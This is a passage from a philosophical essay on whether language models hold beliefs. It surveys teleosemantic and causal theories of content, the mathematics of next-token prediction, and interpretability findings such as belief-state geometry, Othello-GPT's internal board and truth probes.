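Whether the comparison holds depends on what made the model's states successful. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the problem with a toy that sorts balls by letting only the smallest fall through its holes. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Similarly, a state inside a model might match both where Burundi is and what people write about its location. Pre-training could keep the state because of either match, and the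 state's function depends on which one it was.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pre-training changes a model's weights based on how probable words are, given the words before them. Pre-training favours the most likely continuation even if it is inappropriate given what the words mean. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can penalize such a continuation because it is inappropriate.

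Changing each example supports this view. If every text had placed Burundi north of Rwanda while the countries stayed where they are, pre-training would have rewarded the model for doing the same, because a base model's success depends on the text. But if pellets that looked just like flies had replaced the flies, the frog would have snapped at them and starved, because its success depends on the flies themselves, which feed it, as well as on how they look.

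One possible response is that a child who learns geography from an atlas would also be wrong if every atlas were wrong, but she would still have a belief about Burundi. However, she also has senses and habits of checking that evolution and experience have shaped through contact with the world, and a base model has nothing comparable. A teleosemanticist can therefore say that her belief gets its function from those senses and habits.

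### The Vector Grounding Problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the vectors, or lists of numbers, inside a model could be about dogs or uranium. They say that having such states may not amount to having a mind, so their argument concerns content and leaves open whether the states are beliefs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state needs two things to be about something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, and, as they put it in a later blog post about their paper, some process such as evolution or training must have selected the state because carrying the information helped the system succeed.

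They think language models can meet the first condition through text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it, through a chain of testimony that leads back to people who have handled it. A model trained on what people write is one more link in that chain. The way people use words also reflects the world. For example, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that "red" may appear near "orange" more often than near "green", partly because the colours are more alike.

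The second condition is harder to meet, and richer input alone doesn't help. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records, over a lifetime, everything a person sees, hears and feels, along with every movement they make. Engineers then train a model on many such recordings to predict the next moment. The model would have far more information about how the world looks and feels than a text model has, but its score would still depend on matching a recording, just as a text model's score depends on matching a text. They conclude that seeing and having a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to be about the world.

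Their main argument therefore relies on fine-tuning. When engineers reward a model for accurate answers, its success depends on how the world is, and training preserves states because they carry the relevant information. They make the same claim about pre-training more tentatively, and mostly for limited domains such as board games. A model that has to predict legal moves will do better if it keeps track of the pieces, because their positions determine which moves are legal. In this case, unlike in geography, the text can't diverge from what it describes. In an earlier discussion of their work, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes them as sympathetic to the view that pre-training alone doesn't connect a model's states to the world in the right way.

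*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* doubts that even fine-tuning meets the second condition. It argues that a base model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards what people believe. A rater who mistakenly thinks Burundi is north of Rwanda will reward a model for agreeing, so the reward depends on the rater's opinion. Hofweber and colleagues raise this worry about their own proposal and add that human perception may likewise show people only how things appear.

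This makes it harder to deny beliefs to base models while granting them to chatbots. If what people write is too indirectly linked to the truth, what people approve of may be too. If approval is close enough because people usually approve of true answers, then text might also be close enough on subjects where people usually write true things. A defender of this distinction can still point to rewards that don't depend on opinion, such as a program that checks whether a sum is correct. Such training selects for right answers directly, but mostly on subjects where a program can check them.

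### Theories that don't require selection

Teleosemantics is only one theory of how states get their content. Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, and argue that language models can meet all of them. Only one of the five concerns selection. The other four are that an internal state must carry information about the world, that it must help cause what the system does, that reasoning with it must follow patterns familiar from everyday psychology, and that relations among such states must mirror relations in the world.

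Goldstein and Levinstein's comparison between gradient descent and natural selection is not enough to make their case for the selection condition, because it would show only that a model's weights have functions. Hofweber and colleagues agree that a model's states are supposed to do something, and dispute only whether truth is part of that function. To answer them, Goldstein and Levinstein also need their point about the physics textbook.

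On some causal theories, what a state is about depends on what caused it, not on what it was selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein use the example of a photograph of an identical twin. It looks equally like both sisters, but it is a picture of the one who stood in front of the camera. Similarly, a model's states could be about cats because cats caused people to write about them, and that writing shaped the states. On such a theory, it doesn't matter whether engineers rewarded the model for predicting text, translating it or summarizing it.

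Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that mirroring the world isn't enough by itself, because such matches are too easy to find. Four coins on a table might be arranged like four towns on a map, and also like four stars in the sky. Something else has to make the coins stand for the towns, such as a person using them to plan a trip.

Causal-role theories classify a state as a belief rather than, say, a wish by what it does, regardless of its history. Grzankowski and colleagues call a state an "F-belief", after Fodor, if it has a proposition as its content and plays the role of belief in everyday psychology. They accept that human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness, but think a system with an F-belief would still have a genuine, if simpler, mental state. They also argue that nobody understands minds well enough to say confidently which histories a mental state requires. It is fair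 to ask critics to justify requiring a particular history, but the same uncertainty means that defenders can't rule the requirement out.

Someone who defines belief by its role can still say that belief aims at truth. A belief normally changes when the evidence goes against it, while a daydream doesn't have to, and this is a difference in how the states work now. The philosopher Grace Helton, for instance, argues that a person has a belief only if they can revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that although a language model's weights stay fixed after training, the model can still respond to new evidence within a conversation. They suggest that, on Helton's view, its occurrent states could count as beliefs even if the information stored in its weights could not.

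But an F-belief needs content, and a theory of content may still require a certain history. A philosopher could define belief by its present role and still think that only selection can make a mental state be about Burundi.

### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson devised the standard test of whether history matters. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact molecular copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and goes home to work on philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman would have any thoughts. He argued that it can't recognize his friends because it has never met them.

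A theory that bases all functions on history implies that Swampman believes nothing, and that even his heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood. Most people find this hard to accept, because he stops at red lights, laughs at jokes and gives sound advice. Millikan and Papineau accept such results. Papineau compared his theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. He meant the theory to describe what beliefs are in the actual world, so he thought intuitions about an imaginary creature carried little weight against it. Dretske's version is less harsh in the long run, because Swampman would start to acquire functions as he learned.

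Theories that ignore history instead have trouble explaining what a belief is about. Suppose Swampman says "Ana is late", and Davidson's friend Ana has an identical twin. Swampman has never met either woman, so nothing in his past makes his thought about Ana rather than her sister. Those who think he has beliefs can say that this one has no definite subject, or that other people's use of the name will settle whom he means, but they can't appeal to the history that would settle it for anyone else. They also have to explain, without appealing to functions, why a state that usually occurs in certain conditions is wrong when it occurs outside them.

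Unlike Swampman, a language model has a long history of training, so a closer parallel is a pair of models. Suppose two engineers train identical networks, with the same starting weights, on the same files in the same order. One chose the files because experts had checked them, while the other chose them because they were cheap and got accurate files by luck. The finished models have the same weights, so they respond in the same way to any prompt.

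Hofweber and colleagues hold that training on true text can give a model's states the function of being true only if the text's truth is part of the purpose of the training. On this view, the first model may have beliefs and the second may not, though no experiment on the models could tell them apart. A follower of Dretske would probably treat the two alike, since the same text caused the same weight changes at every step. The disagreement is about whether a state gets its function from the designer's purpose or from whatever caused training to keep the state. Hofweber and colleagues say that more work is needed on what makes truth the standard for a state.

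### Where the argument still stands

The argument from history fails on Schwitzgebel's and Dennett's views of belief, because neither makes belief depend on how a system came to be the way it is. For Schwitzgebel, belief depends on the system's dispositions to behave, think and feel in certain ways. For Dennett, it depends on how well attributing beliefs and desires to the system predicts its behaviour. Davidson also explained belief through the interpretation of behaviour, but he thought that thoughts get their content partly from past contact with the things they are about. A critic could use his view against a model that has only ever received text, but the objection would apply to any text-only model, whether or not it was trained to predict the next token.

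A representationalist who defines belief by causal role can also reject the argument, as long as they explain content without appealing to selection. If they adopt teleosemantics, they have to ask what selected the model's states and why.

If designers' purposes determine what a state is for, the argument is strongest against base models whose designers wanted only a good predictor of text. It would not apply in the same way to a chatbot that engineers had trained to be truthful. Few people who call chatbots "just" next-token predictors mean to make an exception for chatbots trained this way.

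On a selection theory like Dretske's, whether a model's states have the function of tracking the world may depend on the subject. Some states might have that function, even without fine-tuning, if the model could predict text on the subject well only by keeping track of what the text was about. They would not have it if following common phrases was enough to predict the text.

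## What does predicting text well require a model to track?

Shanahan's claim that no mechanism in a base model can be sensitive to truth depends on the premise that a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones using text alone. One way to test this premise is to work out what a perfect text predictor would have to compute, and then ask how close real models come.

### The lowest possible loss

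In the New Orleans example, the average loss was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the actual frequencies. To see why this holds in general, suppose that in a given context the possible next tokens really occur with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and that a model gives them probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. The model incurs a loss of −ln *q*ᵢ whenever token *i* comes next, so its expected loss is

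L(*q*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ.

Subtracting the expected loss of a model whose probabilities are exactly right gives

L(*q*) − L(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

For any positive number *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, and the two are equal only when *x* is 1. If we substitute *q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ for *x*, the sum Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) is at most Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ), which is zero because each set of probabilities adds to 1. The difference in loss is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when every *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ.

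The true probabilities for the next token depend on all the earlier tokens, so a perfect predictor has to use anything in them that changes those probabilities.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose each text in a collection records the tosses of a single coin as a string of H's and T's. For each text, someone picks at random either a fair coin or one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, but doesn't record which in the text.

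Suppose the first three tosses are heads. A fair coin does this with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, and the biased coin with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Since the two coins were equally likely at the start,

P(biased | HHH) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85,

and the best forecast for the fourth toss is

P(heads | HHH) ≈ 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84.

A model that ignored the tosses would always forecast 0.7, the average for the two coins. Its expected loss on the fourth toss would be 0.49, compared with 0.44 for the better forecast. If the third toss had been tails, the probability of bias would have been only 0.39, and the best forecast would have been 0.66.

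If *b* is the probability that the coin is biased, the best forecast is 0.5 + 0.4*b*, so anyone who knows the forecast can calculate *b*. A perfect predictor must therefore compute something equivalent to a degree of belief about the coin, even though it receives only letters and nobody rewards it for identifying the coin. Text can contain evidence about what produced it, and training on prediction rewards a model for using that evidence.

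The predictor doesn't need to store *b* itself. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so it could count the heads and tails and look up the forecast in a table. It could also keep running odds, multiplying them by 1.8 for each head and by 0.2 for each tail. These methods give identical forecasts, so a representationalist would have to look inside the system to tell which one it used.

### Probability states inside small networks

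Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for small transformers trained on text generated by hidden Markov models, which move between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each hidden state is. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state, whether or not it counts as a belief in the philosophical sense.

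Their first process had three hidden states and three tokens. Because they had built it, they could calculate the exact belief state after any sequence. The belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. They then fitted a linear formula that estimated the probabilities of the three hidden states from 64 numbers in the trained network's final layer, and the estimates closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence and refitted the formula, every point landed in the middle of the triangle, so the fitting method alone had not produced the pattern.

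In that process, an observer can work out the belief state from the next-token probabilities alone, so the result can't show that the network tracked anything more. The second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, an observer should forecast the second at 50-50, whether the first was 0 or 1. But the observer still needs to remember the first bit to predict the third.

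Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of different belief states. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the differences in next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). So a network trained only to predict the next token had kept information relevant to later tokens. The researchers found this information only when they combined the activity of all the layers.

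They also report that someone had hand-built a transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the belief states in this linear form. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require that form. They didn't test whether their trained networks used these states to make predictions.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how such networks build the states. Bayes' rule revises the probabilities one token at a time, but attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. They found that attention starts from the average probabilities and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for tokens further back. A later step in the same layer brings the result close to the exact Bayesian answer.

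The processes in these experiments had at most five hidden states, and the networks saw no other text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore tested six openly available language models on long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the models' training data probably didn't include them. Linear probes recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing a model's belief state with a different one shifted its predictions towards those that the new state implied. Inserting a random state as a control didn't shift the predictions towards that target.

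This is better evidence that the models use the belief state, but Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. They also say that the whole effect could come from the part of the belief state that determines the next-token forecast. It is unresolved whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions.

Strings of three letters are also very unlike English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that a transformer's ability to model belief states in an artificial language doesn't show that it models them in a natural one. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise treats as an open question whether such structures arise for the hidden variables of ordinary text, such as what a passage refers to.

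### When most documents are wrong

People write most text, and they are often wrong about their subject. Suppose that of 100 documents on whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, 70 repeat the myth that it does. Without further cues, the best forecast gives a probability of 0.7 that a document will repeat the myth, even though the myth is false.

Cues about the writer improve prediction. Suppose 80 of the documents are forum posts, of which 68 repeat the myth, and 20 come from medical websites, of which 2 do. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of document has an expected loss of 0.61 on this point. A model that can will give the myth a probability of 0.85 in a forum post and 0.1 on a medical website, which lowers its expected loss to 0.40. To do this, it has to distinguish the myth from the fact and connect each with the people who state it, but it doesn't have to record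 which is true.

A general distinction between true and false would help a model predict text if errors came in clusters. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this idea the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They support it with a set of news articles in which annotators had labelled events certainly true or certainly false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was about twice that. The labels are an imperfect measure of error because labels of this kind usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a meeting did not take place would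 supply a "false" event without containing an error.

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which each text states two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. Either both are correct or both are filled in at random. A model can therefore check the first fact against what it has memorized to determine how much to rely on its memory when predicting the second. If half the texts are correct and there are very many possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second fact by 0.69 nats. Small transformers trained on such texts first memorized the facts, and much later developed an internal state that separated correct texts from incorrect ones.

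In this way, prediction alone could produce something like a marker of truth. But the correct answer in this language is also the most frequent one, so the marker could equally be tracking what texts usually say. In the knuckle example, the correct answer and the most frequent one differ. A model might still sort the documents correctly by picking up that writers who deny the myth are also right about other medical matters. It could do nearly as well by recognizing a medical style of writing. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models infer from the context whether they are continuing text by a truthful kind of writer, which raises the same question of whether they track truth or surface features that go with it.

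In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so that both kinds were equally frequent. A model that only copied the frequencies would divide its probability evenly between them. When the errors were random, the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solutions 59 per cent of the probability. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions.

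When the errors all followed one false rule, the largest model's share of correct solutions was 49 per cent. In most of Krestnikov's tests, a consistent falsehood was as easy to learn as the truth, though one false rule did slightly worse and he can't fully explain why. If that pattern also holds for ordinary text, prediction may filter out some scattered mistakes, but it will do little against a widely repeated, self-consistent doctrine such as astrology.

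### Do models track speakers instead of facts?

Some researchers conclude that language models represent what various people would say, and have no view of their own about what is true. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single writer, and nothing in it identifies which group the writer belongs to.

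Andreas trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 such articles. Of the articles it generated, 31 per cent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 per cent were consistent with the second, and the remaining 36 per cent mixed the two sets. He could read the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When he started the network in a state typical of the first type, 89 per cent of the propositions it produced came from that type's beliefs.

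He takes this to show how a language model can represent an author's beliefs and use them to generate text. But he denies that a model trained on authors who disagree should, as a whole, have a belief about any proposition, because "these beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context".

The experiment shows that a model can predict text without having a view of its own. It can't show that real models lack one, because no facts made either set of propositions in the encyclopedia true, so the network could not have lowered its loss by tracking truth. Real authors who disagree about vaccines mostly agree about where Burundi is, partly because of where it actually is. A model that represents what a careful geographer would say about Burundi has a state that varies with the truth, at least on subjects that geographers get right. But representing someone's belief is different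 from sharing it. A historian, for example, can work out what Ptolemy would have said about the planets without believing any of it.

#### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They say a chatbot that continues a script, as BOT does, is playing the character the script describes. They prefer to think of the model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. With a chatbot, they write, "it is role-play all the way down". A character can appear to have beliefs, but in their view the simulator has none.

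Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object does not normally settle on one. It gives answers that are consistent with each other, and at the end it names an object that fits them. If the user asks it to generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had really thought of an object couldn't do this. (The authors point out that a chatbot could fix an object by writing it down in a hidden note.)

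The example works because the game leaves the answer open. A good chatbot repeatedly asked which country is south of Rwanda would keep answering "Burundi". That it doesn't commit to an object in the game is therefore weak evidence about its grasp of geography.

Shanahan and colleagues also consider a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which therefore names France as champion. They describe it as playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. But it would make the same error if it were playing a journalist, a football coach or a schoolteacher. The simplest explanation is that the model stores the information once and uses it for all of these characters. Whether that stored information amounts to beliefs depends on how the model uses it, which the idea of role play doesn't settle.

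### Copied falsehoods and invented birthdays

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. To make the test hard, they dropped many of the questions that GPT-3 answered correctly in early trials. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94 per cent truthfully.

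Larger models generally gave truthful answers less often. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods and attribute them to the training objective, since a model that is better at predicting text is also better at predicting the superstitions in it. They acknowledge that some questions may have caused errors for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

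Andreas uses the same test to argue that models can tell the two kinds of answer apart. He reports that GPT-3's truthful answers rose from about 38 per cent to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed them to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when it contained conspiracy theories. The model seems to be switching between speakers, but the professor prompt may have led GPT-3 to avoid making claims more than it helped GPT-3 make correct ones. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, and only 21 per cent of the best model's answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt made no significant difference to the share of answers that were both.

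A model can also write falsehoods that no one has ever written. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all in the wrong season.

They show that the objective leads to such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often new items will turn up, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It could avoid this by answering "I don't know", but obituary writers give a date of birth and hardly ever say they don't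 know it, so a model that matches their style will give a date too.

A model that matched the true distribution exactly would make no such errors if the text contained none, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. Real models fall furthest short of this ideal where the training text contains the least information, so they may invent birthdays for obscure people but seldom get Einstein's wrong. The invented dates are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks beliefs about well-documented matters, though they do show that a model's confident sentences don't always express beliefs.

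Kalai and colleagues add that post-training reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions. But they argue that developers encourage guessing by judging models on tests that penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know."

### The professor and the octopus

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew the most optimistic conclusion from the mathematics of prediction when he said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led someone to write it. He said this in a 2023 interview that Shai and colleagues quote. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, develops the point with an example. Suppose that in an online interview, a student asks an old physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before replying. To predict the reply,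 a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question and apply what they know. If it can do this for an answer that nobody has given before, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

Unlike the coin forecaster, this model couldn't succeed with a table, because the answer is new. But the argument assumes that the model predicts new answers correctly, and training lowers the loss long before the model can do that. A model can improve greatly on such interviews by learning grammar, technical vocabulary and the standard answers to standard questions. GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers shows that a good predictor can be far from having a general method. The argument also assumes that a system that reasons well enough to produce the professor's answer thereby understands it, which Bender and Koller deny.

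In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting how each person will reply. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers. It does well at small talk. When the person on the other island describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus can reply that this is a great idea, because similar remarks have received similar replies. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has some sticks, and that she needs to know how to defend herself. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help her, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

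The octopus fails partly because it has read so little. The two castaways may never have discussed bears, but a large language model's training text includes many accounts of bear attacks, and such a model can give sensible advice about them. This makes the example a weaker prediction of what text-trained systems will be able to do, but it does not refute Bender and Koller's main assumption that no quantity of words can supply meaning. On that view, even good advice about the bear has meaning only because the castaway reads it as advice.

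The coin example shows where the two sides disagree. After three heads, a perfect predictor has a state equivalent to 85 per cent confidence that the coin is biased. It would be in the same state if the letters came from a loaded die or a computer program with the same odds. Shai and colleagues point out more generally that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same text, so prediction can reveal only the structure they share. A supporter of the octopus argument can say that a system that knows only this structure knows nothing about coins. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that the state carries information about the coin because a coin in fact produced the letters. They would also ask whether training selected the state for carrying that information. Both sides can accept that the state is sensitive to which coin is in use, and this is enough to answer Shanahan's claim that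 no mechanism in a text predictor could be sensitive to truth.

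## What have researchers found inside trained models?

Shai and colleagues studied networks trained only on strings of letters generated by a process with a few hidden states. A board game offers a richer test, because the researcher knows where every piece is and can give the network only the list of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell whether a move is legal, a player has to know the current colour of discs that may have flipped several times.

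### A board that nobody described

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. The network's input did not include the rules or the board, or indicate that squares such as C4 and C5 are neighbours. In games it had not seen, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

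To check whether the network had memorized its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. When they tested the new network on ordinary games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.02 per cent of the time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that a lookup table is an implausible explanation, because a table would have had no entries for the missing games.

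Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the 512 numbers in each layer, classifying every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up the numbers using fixed weights, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer of their own got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves and work out the board by itself. But the same kind of probe got about a quarter of squares wrong on an untrained network, so the probe alone does not explain the low error rate on the trained one.

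In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network sorts discs by whether they belong to the current player or the opponent, not by colour, so a black disc changes category every turn. The earlier linear probes had used the wrong categories. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for those using black, white and empty.

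An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not be using it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal state so that one disc appeared to have a different colour, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If ten moves were legal, they took the ten moves the network rated most likely and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. Memory of past games can't explain that result, because those boards could not have appeared in the training data. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result (0.10 errors against 2.72) just by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the network's activations.

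The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use a shortcut, since most of the few squares still empty late in a game are legal moves. But editing the board representation still changed the network's moves in the second half of the game, so the network seems to use more than one method.

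These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a next-token objective can produce only statistics about which tokens occur together. They provide less evidence about whether models represent truth, because Othello-GPT never encountered a text that was mistaken about the board.

### Planning a rhyme and counting characters

Anthropic has studied the internals of its commercial chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a poem, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word, without much forethought, and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

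In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that states associated with possible rhymes were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When they suppressed the state for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a state for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. They could redirect the ending only by intervening at the line break.

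*What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models similar to Haiku's. But *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter test. It counts a model as planning a word only if the same internal state helps cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models passed in simple cases. For example, a state representing "accountant" led them to write "an" instead of "a" before it. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

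A planned rhyme is more like an intention than a belief, since no fact about the world makes "rabbit" correct or incorrect. But it refutes the idea that a model computes nothing beyond the next token.

Counting is closer to belief because a count can be wrong. Many texts have lines of a fixed width, and to predict their line breaks, a model has to compute whether the next word will fit. Suppose the width is 40 characters, the current line has 33, and the next word is "elephant". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 42 characters, so the model should predict a line break. But the model receives only tokens, which vary in length, and not characters or the page width.

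Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Haiku does this. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position along a curve, with nearby totals close together. They compare the states that represent this count to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Attention then combines the count with the line width to estimate how much room is left. The researchers also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the count. The model can therefore misrepresent a line's length, much as the frog's detector can fire at a pellet.

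### Words that a model is ready to use

These studies each began with a particular task. A more recent one from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), looks for any concept that a model is in a position to talk about. Gurnee and the other researchers measured how a small change to a model's activations at one layer affects its final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

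J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(current layer, token t),

where h is the list of numbers at a given layer and token, and t′ is either t or a later token. If they multiply the model's current activations by J and apply its usual final step, they get a ranked list of words. These are the words that the activations would tend to make the model say, now or later, in an average context. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to mention something from what the model is about to write in one particular text.

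When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers. Their method also picked up the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other cases, the method showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its raw sequence.

The model also uses these states. When the researchers suppressed them, it could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new states undid most of the improvement. A state that affects both what a system would say and how it acts plays part of the role that philosophers assign to belief.

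But "halfway" is a concept, while the content of a belief is a whole proposition, such as that the count is half finished. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. A critic could also point out that it finds only predictions of tokens further ahead, since it selects states by their effect on later words. But such a state can prepare a model to write "bug" because the code contains a bug, and it then carries information about the code.

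The researchers named their paper after a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Two neuroscientists who work on that theory asked the researchers questions before publication. The researchers revised the paper partly in response, according to Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

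Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 had both been through post-training, so the results don't show how much next-token prediction would have produced on its own. Much of the research on truth is more useful here because it used base models.

### Is there an internal mark of truth?

To look for a state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones, researchers usually give a model many statements of both kinds, record its activations at the end of each, and train a probe to sort them. A linear probe calculates

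P(true) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations. If statements further along it are more likely to be true, researchers call it a truth direction.

A probe can score well without having found the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

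In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents some property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to do its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The reversed forecasts meet the first condition but not the second. Othello-GPT's internal board does well on all three. When it is edited so that it no longer matches the real game, the network predicts moves that are illegal in that game.

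#### Probes that learned the wrong property

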